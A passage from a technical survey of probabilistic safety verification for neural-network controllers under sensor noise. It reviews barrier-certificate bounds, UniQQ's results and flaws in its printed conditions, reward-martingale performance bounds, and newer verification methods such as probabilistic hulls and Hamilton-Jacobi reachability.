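With B(x₀) = 0.01, c = 0.0005 and λ = 1, the bound is 0.94 for 100 steps but only 0.49 for 1,000. It reaches zero at 1,980 steps, which is about 40 seconds for a controller that acts every 0.02 seconds. The decline may come from the certificate rather than the system, so a low bound does not show that the system is dangerous.

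### UniQQ's results and the gaps in its theory

Zhi and colleagues added uniform noise to the four systems they had already certified without noise. The tests of almost-sure safety used noise of up to 0.03 for the pendulum and cart-pole, 0.04 for TORA and 0.2 for B1. They proved TORA safe with noise of up to 0.02, but simulated runs failed at 0.04. For TORA at 0.02 and the cart-pole at 0.01, only the 2-inductive form, which looks two steps ahead, produced a proof.

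The table shows the average time in seconds to find a certificate for an unlimited horizon.

| Task | Lower bound | Lower bound, 2-inductive | Upper bound | Upper bound, 2-inductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 2,319 | 1,876 | 2,892 | 2,275 |
| Pendulum | 1,942 | 1,524 | 2,283 | 1,492 |
| TORA | 280 | 219 | 895 | 651 |
| B1 | 587 | 314 | 1,127 | 840 |

The 2-inductive form saves about a quarter of the time on average but gives looser bounds. Its lower bound is 1 − 2B(x₀) − c, which for the values above is 0.9795 instead of 0.99. To tighten the bounds, Zhi and colleagues simulate the system during training and penalize a candidate function whose bound is far from the simulated frequency. This improved the lower bounds by 47.5 percent on average and the upper bounds by 31.7 percent.

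The reported probabilities are averages over 10,000 random starting states. A few dangerous states can have little effect on an average, so a safety case should use the limit ε, which applies to every starting state.

In the paper's plots, the computed bounds enclose the simulated frequencies. But several of the conditions cannot be right as printed. For an upper bound on safety over unlimited time, B must be larger on the starting states than anywhere in the unsafe set, and at every state outside the unsafe set it must be smaller than its average at the next step by a fixed factor. No function can satisfy both conditions, because where B is largest, its average at the next step would have to be larger still. Dropping the limit on B in the unsafe set removes the contradiction, and the bound then holds.

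The exponential lower bound for finite horizons has a similar problem. It replaces the fixed increase c with the condition that the average value of B at the next step is at most B(x)/α + β. For example, a system might become unsafe with a probability of 0.1 at every step, whatever its state. Setting B to 1 on the unsafe states and 0 elsewhere satisfies all the printed conditions with α = 2 and β = 0.1. The formula then gives a lower bound of 0.85 on the probability of staying safe for two steps, but the true probability is 0.9², or 0.81. The formula is correct if α is below 1 and β is not negative.

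The check on a trained certificate matters more, because every proof depends on it. UniQQ tests the average condition on a grid of states with spacing τ. To cover the states in between, it requires the average to fall by at least

ζ = τ · L_B · (1 + L_f · (1 + L_π)),

where the L's limit how steeply B, the plant and the network can change. For the unlimited horizon, B would have to fall by this margin even at the grid point closest to its minimum. It cannot, because that grid point is at most τ · L_B above the minimum and ζ is larger. As printed, then, the test rejects every useful certificate, and the tool must have used some other test or accepted certificates without a complete proof.

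The linear bound for a finite horizon avoids this difficulty. If the average does not rise at any grid point, it rises by at most ζ at any other state, so the user can set c = ζ. A finer grid makes c smaller, so the guarantee lasts longer, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The largest systems in these tests have four state variables.

### Bounds on performance

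Noise can also make a controller perform badly without making it unsafe. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, bound the expected total reward, the quantity that reinforcement learning tries to maximize. They look for a function h of the state that is always at least the current reward plus the average of h at the next step. If h is never below K when the task ends, the expected total reward from the starting state x₀ is at most h(x₀) − K. If h is instead always at most that sum, the expected total reward is at least h(x₀) − K′, where K′ is the largest value of h when the task ends.

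For example, let the small loop start at x = 1 with sensor errors of up to 0.2 that average zero. It adds a penalty of x at every step and stops once x is at most 0.2. Each step halves x on average, so h(x) = 2x equals the current penalty plus the average value of h after the next step. Since h starts at 2 and ends between 0 and 0.4, the expected total penalty is between 1.6 and 2.

The method requires the expected time until the task ends to be finite, which the user must prove separately. If the chance of a very long run falls exponentially with its length, the method can also bound the probability that the total reward is far outside the expected range. Zhi and colleagues applied it to Mountain Car, a cart-pole and two small benchmarks. In these models, the plant and policy are deterministic and only the measurement is random. A bound on reward is also a bound on safety only if the reward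 is designed to measure safety.

### Newer methods and what they assume

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a network without a plant and computes a guaranteed range for the probability that its output is safe when its input follows a known distribution. The method uses samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then divides the input space with regression trees and refines the regions that matter most. If regions proved safe contain 90 percent of the probability and regions proved unsafe contain 4 percent, the probability of a safe output lies between 90 and 96 percent. In a closed loop, the distribution of the next state becomes the input to the following step and rarely has a simple formula, so the method does not extend directly to many steps.

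Other researchers are improving the barrier conditions. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives upper bounds on the probability that a discrete-time system stays safe for a limited time, and lower bounds on the probability that a continuous-time system reaches a goal while avoiding unsafe states. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification in Stochastic Discrete-Time* (2025) compares such methods. These methods apply to stochastic systems in general, so using them on a neural controller still requires a verifier that can bound the network.

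These conditions average over the noise, so the user has to know its distribution. UniQQ also draws each error independently, while real faults often persist. In the small loop with random actions, two wrong actions in a row have a probability of 1 percent if they are independent, but the probability would be 10 percent if a faulty sensor caused them and stayed faulty. A racing car passing a reflective wall is closer to the second case, because the same rays can fail at many consecutive steps.

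When the distribution is unknown, a worst-case method is safer. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses controllers that act on an uncertain estimate of the state. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability usually treats uncertainty as an opponent and computes which states remain safe whatever the opponent does. It needs only limits on the error, and it can handle persistent faults within those limits. But the standard way to solve the underlying equation uses a grid over the whole state space. With 100 points per variable, a plant with four state variables needs 100 million grid points.
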